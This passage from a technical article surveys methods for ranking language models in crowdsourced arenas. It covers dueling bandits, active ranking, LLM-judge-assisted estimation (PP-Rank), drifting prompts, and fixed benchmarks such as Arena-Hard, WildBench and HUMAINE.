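2. The platform draws a pair of models. It may use the prompt and all earlier votes to set the probability $\pi_t(a \mid x_t)$ of each pair $a$.
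3. The user votes. If the pair is A and B, A wins with probability $p_{AB}(x_t)$.
4. After $T$ votes, the platform names one model as the best.

The platform's goal is either to maximize the chance of identifying the best model with a fixed number of votes, or to use as few votes as possible while keeping the chance of a mistake below a limit such as 5%.

The problem becomes much simpler if the platform ignores the prompt when it picks the two models. Model A then beats model B with probability $\theta_{AB}$, its average win rate against B over all prompts, and each vote on this pair is like another toss of the same biased coin. The differences between prompts become part of the noise, and the platform can use existing methods for comparing the same items repeatedly. This only works while the population of prompts and voters stays the same.

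### What "best" means

Suppose three models have these average win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Model B | 45% | – | 90% | 67.5% |
| Model C | 45% | 10% | – | 27.5% |

There are at least three ways to pick a winner:

- The Condorcet winner is the model that beats every other model more than half the time. Here it is A.
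- The Borda winner is the model with the highest average win rate against the others. Here it is B, because it beats C so often.
- The Bradley–Terry winner is the model with the highest fitted score. It depends on how much each pair counts. If all pairs count equally, B leads A by about 63 points. If A–B makes up 80% of the battles and the platform doesn't correct for this, A leads B by about 19 points.

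With equal weights, the Bradley–Terry winner is always the Borda winner. The fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and a model with a higher score has more predicted wins.

Someone choosing between A and B should probably take A, since B's wins over C don't matter to them. Without C, B's average would drop to 45% and A would win by every definition. But a Condorcet winner may not exist, as in the three-model cycle described earlier, where every model loses to one of the others.

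Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of models that wins at least half the time against any single model. Such a mixture always exists. In the cycle, it uses each of the three models a third of the time. Adding an identical copy of a model can change the Borda winner, but a von Neumann winner remains one. The drawback is that a buyer who wants one model gets a mixture of several.

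### Showing good answers or finding the winner

*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) studies a search engine that learns from its users' clicks. The engine merges the results of two ranking formulas into one list, and the clicks show which formula the user prefers. The users choose the queries, as in an arena.

A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which each pull compares two options instead of giving one of them a score. Yue and Joachims wanted to avoid showing people bad results while the engine was still learning. They measured this cost as regret. If $\theta_{*A_t}$ is the best option's win rate against the first option in comparison $t$, and $\theta_{*B_t}$ is the same for the second, then

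$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[(\theta_{*A_t} - 0.5) + (\theta_{*B_t} - 0.5)\right]$$

Suppose the best model in an arena beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time. A battle between B and C adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret. A battle between the best model and B adds 0.1, and a battle between the best model and itself adds nothing.

A platform that only minimised regret would therefore end up pairing its top-ranked model with itself, which gives no information about which model is best. Identifying the best model requires repeatedly comparing the top-ranked model with its closest rival. Low regret also doesn't require telling close models apart, because if the best model beats its rival 51% of the time, mistaking one for the other adds only 0.01 to regret per appearance.

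Yue and Joachims used an algorithm that keeps one formula and repeatedly tests a slightly altered version of it. When the altered version wins, the algorithm moves the formula a small step in that direction. They proved that total regret after $T$ comparisons grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$. With sixteen times as many comparisons, this limit is eight times as high, so the limit on average regret halves. The proof requires a continuous range of formulas whose quality has a single peak, so it doesn't cover an arena, which compares a list of separate models.

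*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) turned to a finite set of options, which is closer to an arena. One assumption about preferences, strong transitivity, is that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as often as in either of those match-ups. The table above violates this assumption, because A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time but does so only 55% of the time. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) relaxed the assumption to allow some violations of this kind.

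### Active ranking

For a platform that wants to name the winner, the closest match is *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016). Its algorithm ranks items by average win rate. To find the best of $n$ models, it works like this:

1. Compare each undecided model with an opponent drawn at random from all the others.
2. Update the model's share of wins.
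3. Declare a model the best if its share is clearly above the runner-up's, and rule it out if its share is clearly below the leader's.
4. Repeat until every model has been decided.

As in VB-EGE, the algorithm of Shan and colleagues, models that have dropped out can still serve as opponents.

Let $\tau_1$ be the best model's average win rate, $\tau_2$ the runner-up's, and so on. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons needed is

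$$\frac{1}{(\tau_1 - \tau_2)^2} + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{(\tau_1 - \tau_i)^2}$$

Suppose an arena has 50 models, with the runner-up one percentage point behind the leader and the other 48 ten points behind. The formula gives 10,000 + 10,000 + 48 × 100 = 24,800 comparisons. A method that chooses pairs without looking at the results needs about $n/(\tau_1 - \tau_2)^2$, or 500,000. If all 49 rivals were one point behind, the formula would also give 500,000, and adaptive allocation would save nothing.

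These figures are useful for comparing methods, but they are too low to use as budgets. With the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of error, the algorithm would need roughly 2.3 million comparisons for each of the top two models. Heckel and colleagues found these constants very conservative. The narrower margins they used in simulations would reduce the number to about 105,000.

They also proved that, unless some pairs are very one-sided, knowing that the Bradley–Terry model is true reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor. This bound ignores constant factors, so a Bradley–Terry fit may still save many votes in practice. In their simulations with ten items, algorithms built for the Bradley–Terry model did better than active ranking when some win rates were close to 100%. But when they replaced some of the model's win rates with random ones, those algorithms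 often gave wrong answers, while active ranking stayed accurate.

An arena meets one important condition of the theory, because the platform can usually pick any pair of current models. But the theory also requires a winner in every comparison, and many battles end in a tie or a "both are bad" vote. It treats votes as independent, while many votes on Arena come from someone who has already voted in the same session. Above all, it requires each pair to have a fixed win rate, but in an arena that rate changes when the prompts or voters change.

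### Choosing a model for each prompt

In a contextual dueling bandit, the platform receives some information before it picks the pair, which in an arena would be the prompt. Dudík and colleagues look for the best policy, a rule that assigns a model to each prompt, as a router does.

Finding the single best model is a special case in which the only policies are "always use A", "always use B" and so on. One of the paper's algorithms runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks a model, and the copy whose model wins gets a reward. With $K$ models, the number of battles needed to get close to a von Neumann winner grows roughly in proportion to $K$. For purely random pairs, the paper's bound on that number grows with $K^2$.

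The guarantee on regret holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts and preferences, so it still holds when what users want changes. But it covers only past battles. The algorithm can recommend a mixture of models for future prompts only if those prompts come from the same population as the past ones. Even then, the mixture is only approximately the best, so the platform may still not know which of two close models is better.

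### Sharing information between prompts

Low-rank completion, which UCB-E-LRF uses to predict missing scores, works when each example has several scores. Suppose one number describes each model and another describes each prompt. In an arena, a win for model A could mean that A is stronger or that the prompt suits it. More prompts don't settle this, because each one adds another unknown number and only one vote.

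The alternative is to link prompts that have something in common. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) groups prompts into categories, such as coding or mathematics, which recur even though individual prompts don't. It uses a matrix with one row per category and one column per model. Each cell holds the model's Bradley–Terry score in that category.

Li and colleagues assume that this matrix has a low rank. At rank 1, all leads between models grow or shrink by the same factor from one category to another. Suppose A leads B by 60 points in coding and 30 in mathematics. If C leads B by 40 points in coding, then C should lead B by 20 in mathematics. A rank-1 matrix can't represent one pair of models swapping places between categories while another pair keeps its order, but a matrix of slightly higher rank can.

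With ten categories and 30 models, separate Bradley–Terry fits estimate 290 independent numbers, whereas a matrix of rank 2 has only 74. Li and colleagues first estimate the whole matrix roughly from one part of the votes, then use a second part to refine the numbers for each model and a third to refine those for each category. They then give each model a range of possible ranks and classify it as in the top group, outside it or still undecided.

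The method was tested on Arena data with ten categories and 30 leading models. When each category had few votes, it identified the top models much better than separate fits did and gave narrower ranges of ranks.

The method has two limits for this search. The theory requires fixed probabilities for each category and pair, so the platform can't change them in response to the votes. Sharing votes between categories helps most with questions about a single category, such as which model is best at coding, and helps less with an overall ranking, which already uses the votes from every category.

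### Adding an LLM judge's predictions

An LLM judge can read any number of saved prompts and answers, including those from users who left without voting. Its predictions may be biased, so Sargent and colleagues use human votes to correct them in a method called PP-Rank, short for prediction-powered ranking.

For one pair of models, PP-Rank's estimate of the win rate is approximately

$$\hat{\theta}_{AB} = \lambda\,\bar{f}_{\text{unvoted}} + \left(\bar{y} - \lambda\,\bar{f}_{\text{voted}}\right)$$

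Here $\bar{y}$ is A's share of the human votes. The judge's average prediction is $\bar{f}_{\text{voted}}$ on the same battles and $\bar{f}_{\text{unvoted}}$ on a large set of other prompts. Both $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{voted}}$ use inverse-probability weighting. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the judge's predictions affect the estimate.

Suppose A wins 64% of the human votes, but the judge predicted 72% for those battles. On 30,000 other prompts, the judge predicts 70%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 70 + (64 − 72) = 62%. The judge overestimates A by eight points, and the correction removes this bias. The judge's prediction for A is also two points higher on the voted prompts than on the larger set, so the estimate is two points below the raw vote share. The prompts without votes therefore help reduce the effect of chance in which prompts received votes.

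The gain depends on how well the judge predicts individual votes. In the simplest case, with random pairs and an almost unlimited supply of other prompts, a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and votes reduces the variance by 0.6², or 36%, as much as collecting about 56% more votes would. PP-Rank estimates the best $\lambda$ from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In large samples, using the judge never makes the scores less precise overall.

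Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank in their simulated arena of ten models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 other prompts per trial. The judge was an average of ten LLM judges' scores. With a policy that concentrated on the current top five models, the results were:

| | Human votes only | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average number of possible ranks per model | 2.07 | 1.87 |
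| Trials with the whole order correct | 28.6% | 35.7% |

In the separate experiment on finding the best model, adding the judge to the targeted policy raised the share of trials that certified the winner from 52% to 74%. With 200 trials per condition, the 22-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points, assuming independent trials. The judge therefore probably helped at least as much as the better choice of pairs, which had added 14 points.

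Human votes were still essential. When the researchers used only the judge's predictions, the confidence interval for at least one pair excluded the true difference in almost every run.

The gain may not be the same size in a real arena. A reward model supplied the votes, and an LLM judge may agree with another program more often than with people. PP-Rank also needs predictions for all 45 pairs of models on each extra prompt, so all ten models have to answer it, which means 300,000 answers for 30,000 prompts. The dataset already contained these answers, but an arena normally has only two per prompt and would have to pay for the other eight.

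The method also assumes that the extra prompts come from the same population as those with votes. If people vote more often on coding prompts, the unvoted prompts will include too few coding prompts, and the platform will have to reweight them.

### How far the judge can reduce costs

A platform can also use a good judge to save money. It keeps the same precision but shows expensive models less often. Sargent and colleagues simulated this with the four model prices described earlier, using 5,000 battles per trial. They varied how closely the judge's predictions matched users' true chance of preferring each model:

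| Correlation between the judge and true preferences | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

The saving falls quickly as the judge gets worse. Even with a correlation of 0.71, the judge cuts the cost by only a seventh. The calculation covers only the price of the models in the battles, so paying to run the judge and generate extra answers would reduce the saving further.

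Two people can send the same prompt, read the same answers and disagree, so a judge can't predict every vote and the platform still needs voters. The limit that Sargent and colleagues proved therefore still applies. The probability of showing a pair can't fall to zero if the estimate of that pair's win rate is to converge at the usual rate.

Suppose a platform shows two roughly equal models in 1% of its battles. The pair gets 100 votes from the first 10,000 battles and 10,000 votes from the first million, so the margin of error from human votes alone shrinks from 68 points to 7. If the probability of showing the pair instead falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the pair gets about 200 votes from the first 10,000 battles but only 2,000 from the first million. The margin still shrinks, but too slowly, from 48 points to 15.

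This limit applies to estimating a pair's win rate, which is more than a platform needs if it only wants to identify the best model. Once it has ruled out C and D, it can stop comparing them with each other, because the result no longer affects which model comes first. It would still need those votes if it also wanted to publish accurate scores for C and D.

### When prompts change during the search

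Adaptive allocation becomes risky when users' requests change at the same time. Suppose models A and B are equally good. Both beat C 60% of the time in the first month and 40% in the second, when users send different prompts. A wins more of its early votes by chance, so the platform shows it more often in the first month. In the second month the platform shows B more often because B has fewer votes. A's overall win rate against C will therefore tend to be higher than B's, even though the two models are equally good.

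| | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the first month | 800 | 200 |
| Votes in the second month | 200 | 800 |
| Wins in the first month | 480 | 120 |
| Wins in the second month | 80 | 320 |
| Overall win rate | 56% | 44% |

A appears to lead B by 84 points, although the two models did equally well in each month. The comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the month. If the platform had kept the same probabilities throughout, both models would have had the same mix of months and an expected win rate of 50%.

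Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, explain this as a general weakness of bandit algorithms. A randomized trial that assigns options with constant probabilities is protected against changes over time, because such changes affect every option's average in the same way. An algorithm that adjusts these probabilities based on the results loses this protection.

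Arena battles are partly protected from changing conditions, because a change that makes all answers seem equally worse cancels out within each battle. Changes that help one model more than another, such as a rise in coding prompts, are still a danger.

Qin and Russo's solution is called deconfounded Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling chooses each option with the current probability that it is the best. Their version first adjusts for the circumstances of each observation, such as the day or the user's country, and then asks which option would be best for a population with a known mix of circumstances:

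$$r(i) = \sum_{x} w_{\text{target}}(x)\,r(i,x)$$

Here $r(i,x)$ is the average result of option $i$ in circumstances $x$, and $w_{\text{target}}(x)$ is the share of those circumstances in the target population.

In a simulated week-long experiment with 100 users a day, the options' results depended on the day of the week. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the day, often failed to find a good option. A version that adjusted for the day found a nearly optimal one by the end of the week, about as reliably as testing every option equally often, and showed users fewer poor options. A different bandit algorithm failed even with the adjustment, so correcting the analysis isn't always enough. The algorithm must also keep collecting the right observations. Whatever the method, Monday's data can't reveal how users will behave on Saturday.

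An arena could adapt this approach by setting a target mix of prompt categories and adjusting for the category and date of each vote. It would have to extend the method from single scores to comparisons between two models. The adjustment covers only changes that the platform records or includes in its statistical model, and the platform's operators may not know why voters' tastes have changed.

Inverse-probability weighting removes the false lead in the table if the platform recorded the probabilities for each month. The weighted result is an average over those two months and may not describe the third. PP-Rank uses such weights, but its theory assumes that prompts and preferences come from one fixed population. If the extra prompts come from May and the human votes from June, the votes can correct the judge's bias in June but not the difference between the two months' prompts. Sargent and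 colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

As a simple safeguard, the platform can draw the pair with the same fixed probabilities in, say, 10% of battles. It can then rank the models on those votes alone and compare the result with the main ranking. The margins of error would be about three times as wide as if all pairs were drawn this way, but the check would still reveal a false lead as large as the one above.

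### What remains of the 2024 question

Zhou and colleagues asked how to find the best model when the evaluator can choose which two models to compare but not the prompt. Earlier work on active ranking had already solved part of this problem. If the prompts and voters stay the same and every vote names a winner, active ranking finds the model with the highest average win rate with close to the fewest possible votes, and it doesn't need to choose prompts. PP-Rank has since added valid confidence intervals for votes that a platform collects adaptively, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, and a safe way to use LLM judges.

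It is still unclear how many votes a platform can save by matching the pair of models to the prompt. PP-Rank's theory allows this, but none of the policies that Sargent and colleagues tested used the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge predicts the winner between A and B with 95% accuracy on half of all prompts and can only guess on the other half. The platform learns more from human votes on the unpredictable prompts. If it runs 70% of the A–B battles on those prompts instead of 50%, it needs about 13% fewer votes for the same precision.

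Even this gain may disappear when there are many pairs. Every prompt has to go to some pair, and if the same prompts have unpredictable outcomes for all pairs, giving more of them to A and B leaves fewer for the rest. The platform gains only if different prompts are informative about different models.

Changing prompts and missing votes are harder problems. Qin and Russo's method handles changes that the platform can describe, but not yet in battles between two models. No choice of pairs can recover the opinions of users who leave without voting. The savings reported for PP-Rank and VB-EGE come from simulated voters or recorded votes, so a live trial is needed to measure how much of those savings remain when users, prompts and models all change during the search.

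## Can evaluators regain control by turning users' prompts into a fixed test?

A platform that saves its users' prompts can build a fixed test from them. It filters the saved prompts, runs every model on each one it keeps, and has an LLM judge or paid raters compare the answers. This is again a fixed-matrix evaluation, but with prompts from real users.

With a fixed set of prompts, evaluators regain most of the freedom they lack in an arena. They can balance comparisons, collect repeated answers, choose informative prompts and use adaptive methods such as UCB-E. They can also test next year's models on the same prompts as today's.

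However, the people who wrote the prompts can no longer explain what they wanted. Arena ran into this problem when it compared Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo as judges. On a coding question, Claude might choose the answer that taught the user more, while GPT-4-Turbo might choose the more practical one. Either choice could be right, depending on whether the user was studying or had a deadline.

Follow-up turns are also a problem. In a battle, the user can respond to what the two models wrote, but the user's later messages in a saved conversation were replies to a different chatbot. Finally, the prompts get older, and once they are public, developers can train on them.

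### Arena-Hard: 500 prompts out of 200,000

The arena's researchers released the best-known test of this kind, Arena-Hard, in April 2024. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe BenchBuilder, the automated pipeline behind it:

1. Take 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and remove duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts in languages other than English.
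2. Group the rest by meaning into about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo give each prompt one point for each of the seven criteria that the Hard Prompts category also uses, such as specificity and technical accuracy.
4. Discard prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five.
5. Choose 250 of the 500 or so remaining topics at random and take two prompts from each.

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, then compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model, originally GPT-4-0314. For each prompt, it writes its own answer first and then gives one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other. It judges every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position. This takes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the judgments into scores, which Arena-Hard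 reports as win rates against the baseline.

One of the two main measures Li and colleagues used to judge the test's quality was separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Among the 190 pairs that 20 models can form, Arena-Hard separated 166 (87.4%), while MT-Bench separated only 43.

Agreement checks whether the test puts models in the same order as the arena's voters:

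$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{pairs that the arena separates}}$$

Only pairs that the test itself can separate count in the numerator. If the arena separates 100 pairs, and the test puts 90 in the same order, puts 4 in the opposite order and can't separate the other 6, the agreement is 86%. Arena-Hard scored 90.9% and MT-Bench 26.6%. (The paper describes an average over all pairs, but 90.9% would then be impossible, because the arena separated only 85.8% of them. The formula above follows Arena's own definition.)

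The researchers also compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 arena prompts, using one judgment per prompt:

| | Arena-Hard | Random sample 1 | Random sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Agreement | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |

Rankings from the random samples agreed less with the users' own ranking, which is surprising because those samples are closer to what users send. The random samples separated almost as many pairs of models, so a lack of precision can't explain most of the difference. The LLM judge may agree with voters more often on technical questions than on casual requests. If so, filtering for hard prompts partly makes up for the judge's weaknesses, and high agreement doesn't show that the prompts are representative.

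### The current version and its judges

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the 20 models ranged from Llama-2-70B to GPT-4-Turbo and were fairly easy to tell apart. The newer Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 22 more recent models, using each in turn as the baseline.

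With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's human ranking. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.48 means about 74% of pairs were in the same order. In 2024 the correlation was 0.80, or 90% of pairs, though with a different judge and different models.

The choice of baseline explains part of the problem. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so using it as the baseline gave almost no information on those prompts about how the others compared. It produced a correlation of only 0.32, while the best baseline, Qwen3 32B, reached 0.58. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline from the middle of the ranking. Even the best baseline left many pairs of models in the wrong order. Rankings based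 on a single baseline had an average correlation of 0.90 with the ranking the same judge produced from all pairs, so most of the disagreement with voters probably comes from the judge or the prompts.

The test is also too small to separate closely matched models. Suppose one of two models does better on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts against the baseline differ. Detecting this lead 80% of the time takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the baseline, an average pair gets different verdicts on only 45% of prompts, so the test would need about 1,370 prompts in total.

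*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer LLM judges with human votes from LMArena. It measured agreement on individual votes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Seven judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 battles themselves, they reached only 0.2, which would mean agreeing with the voter 60% of the time if both outcomes were equally common. Other people therefore find it about as hard as an LLM does to guess what a voter will prefer, so replacing the LLM judge with paid raters would not recover the information the original user had.

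Random disagreements largely cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models as judges of medical answers, including their own. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Using a different model from the same company may not remove this bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour their own model family. It also warns that a simple comparison can make better answers look like bias.

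Using a panel of models as judges can bring rankings closer to those of voters. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than voters did, and four Claude models 0.8 places lower. With Gemini 1.5 Pro added as a second judge, the OpenAI models ranked an average of 0.4 places lower than they did with voters, and the Claude models 0.4 places higher.

Style is another source of bias. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against the baseline rose from 44.5% to 53.5%. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8%, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias towards long answers differs between model families, so such a correction may not work for every judge.

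A fixed test also needs a fixed judge. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies can change or retire their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores. Judges with downloadable weights avoid this problem. The prompts, by contrast, need regular replacement, but the dataset on LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page was last updated in May 2025.

### WildBench: closer to ordinary use

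Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in *WildBench* that more than 57% of Arena-Hard's original prompts were about coding and debugging. In the arena's votes from mid-2025, 26% of prompts were about coding. The figures come from different periods and classifications, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the filter changed the mix of prompts considerably.

WildBench takes its 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. Lin and colleagues kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user could dominate the test. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers removed those that all three rated easy. They sampled the rest to roughly match WildChat's mix of coding, writing and other uses, and people reviewed the sample. The test therefore has a similar balance of uses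 to WildChat but lacks its easy requests.

The test includes up to four earlier turns of a conversation. Every model continues from the same history, which makes the comparison fair, but the test can't show how the user would have responded to the new answer.

To help the judge, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to write a checklist of 5–10 questions for each task. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist includes questions about whether the essay is long enough, whether it is poetic and whether it contains the references. Checklists raised the correlation between WildBench's scores and the arena's ratings from 0.905 to 0.925. The gain is small, perhaps because a checklist can't spell out what the user left unsaid.

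WildBench compares each model with three baselines of different strengths, which reduces the risk of relying on a baseline that beats every model. A length rule can turn a win into a tie if the winning answer is only slightly better but much longer. Among the top six models, the results of these comparisons correlated at 0.98 with the arena's ratings on hard English prompts, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. With only six models, the difference is weak evidence that WildBench is better.

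### Choosing prompts that avoid ties

Evaluators can also choose prompts to save human effort. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, looked for prompts on which two models' answers would differ enough for people to prefer one. They generated both answers in advance and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i^A \log\frac{p_i^A}{p_i^B}$$

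Here $p_i^A$ is the probability model A gave to the $i$-th token of its own answer, rescaled so that the answer's probabilities add up to 1, and $p_i^B$ is the same for model B. Annotators would start with the prompts that had the highest values.

In the top 20% of prompts, two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, tied 54.64% less often than with a random order. At that rate, 40 ties per 100 comparisons would drop to about 18. Two sizes of Dolly, another early open model, tied 22.36% less often, but ties between Flan-T5 and Dolly rose by 1.4%. Ranking the prompts by cross-entropy, a related measure, reduced ties between Flan-T5 and Dolly by 9.85%.

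The results are early evidence that choosing which examples people judge can reduce the number of votes needed, especially when the models are similar. But the formula compares the models' confidence at each position rather than the content of their answers, so it can miss important differences. The study was also small, with at most 500 prompts per pair. Boubdir and colleagues reported that their ordering of the prompts identified the better Dolly model sooner, but the two models were less than 6 Elo points apart on the full data, too close for so few comparisons to show which was better.

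A live arena would lose the skipped ties for good, but an evaluator with saved prompts can sample some of them later.

### Separating models or representing use

Removing prompts on which two models always tie exaggerates the gap between them but doesn't change their order. The order can change if the models have different strengths on the remaining prompts.

Suppose a platform has saved 10,000 prompts, of which 2,000 are hard and 8,000 are ordinary. Model A beats model B on 70% of the hard prompts and 45% of the ordinary ones, so each wins half of the total. To get a clearer result, the evaluator builds a test of 500 prompts, most of them hard:

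| | Hard | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved prompts | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Prompts in the test | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Wins for A | 280 | 45 | 325 |
| Chance of selection | 20% | 1.25% | |
| Weight | 5 | 80 | |
| Wins after weighting | 1,400 | 3,600 | 5,000 |

A wins 65% of the test, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which gives it a lead of 108 Elo points. The test shows a clear difference between the models, although users as a whole prefer neither. Applying inverse-probability weighting to prompts instead of pairs corrects the result. A then has 5,000 wins out of 10,000, a tie.

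The correction makes the result less precise, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for a simple random sample of 500. An evaluator who wants to know both how the models differ on hard prompts and which one users prefer overall might accept the wider margin or add more ordinary prompts.

Arena-Hard discards every prompt with fewer than six points, so no weighting of its 500 prompts can recover the average over everything users asked. It also takes two prompts from each chosen topic, so a prompt from a topic with 100 suitable prompts was a tenth as likely to be selected as one from a topic with 10. Weighting by topic size would correct for this and give the average over the hard prompts.

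### Choosing the people instead

An evaluator can also choose who votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, did this in HUMAINE. The company recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and paid them £9 an hour to compare 28 models.

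Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models, for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or a tie in five areas: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall quality. An LLM checked for careless participants, and fewer than 1.6% were removed.

Arenas rarely know their voters' ages, but HUMAINE can correct for an unbalanced sample. Suppose half the participants are under 35, while only 30% of the population is. If model A wins 60% of the votes from younger people and 40% from older ones, it ties with its rival in the sample. With the population's shares, A wins only 46%. HUMAINE makes this kind of correction within a Bradley–Terry model that also handles ties:

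$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\sum_g w_g u_{ig}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is model $i$'s general strength, $u_{ig}$ is its adjustment for group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's share in the census. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of age, ethnicity and politics on the same scale as one of them alone.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age made the most difference to the ranking. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

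Participants chose their own topics, so these differences may come partly from what each age group asked about. Arena Expert has the same ambiguity. The topics also differed from the arena's. About 72% of conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical help, so HUMAINE would be a poor guide to coding ability.

HUMAINE chose pairs of models adaptively, favouring those with the most uncertain results. Petrova and colleagues describe weights for groups of people but not for pairs of models, so the scores could still depend on which pairs were compared most often.

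Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust and safety, but in only 10% of those on overall quality. The models may be similarly safe, or ordinary conversations may rarely test their safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest giving people specially designed scenarios for such questions, so evaluators would choose the prompts as well as the participants.

### A live arena, a fixed test or both

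A developer that wants to compare dozens of versions of a model during training needs a fixed test. It can run Arena-Hard on the same prompts every day for about $20 per version. For the final choice between two close versions, it should also collect human votes, because an LLM judge may rank them in the wrong order.

A live arena is better for finding out which general chatbot people currently prefer or whether they have started using chatbots for something new. If the product is for the whole population, a recruited sample like HUMAINE's is a useful check on the arena's self-selected voters.

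A hospital or law firm should build a fixed test from its own staff's requests and ask qualified people to judge the answers. It can overrepresent rare but important cases, such as questions about drug doses, and report the results for those cases separately.

An arena platform can use both a fixed test and live votes. Each month it could draw a random sample of new prompts, giving hard ones a higher but known chance of selection, and keep some prompts from earlier months. An LLM judge could compare all the models on these prompts, and the platform could use live votes to correct the judge's bias, as in PP-Rank. Suppose model A leads B in May but falls behind in June. If A still leads on the May prompts when the platform reruns both models with the same judge, the models probably haven't changed, and the platform should look for a change in the prompts or the voters.
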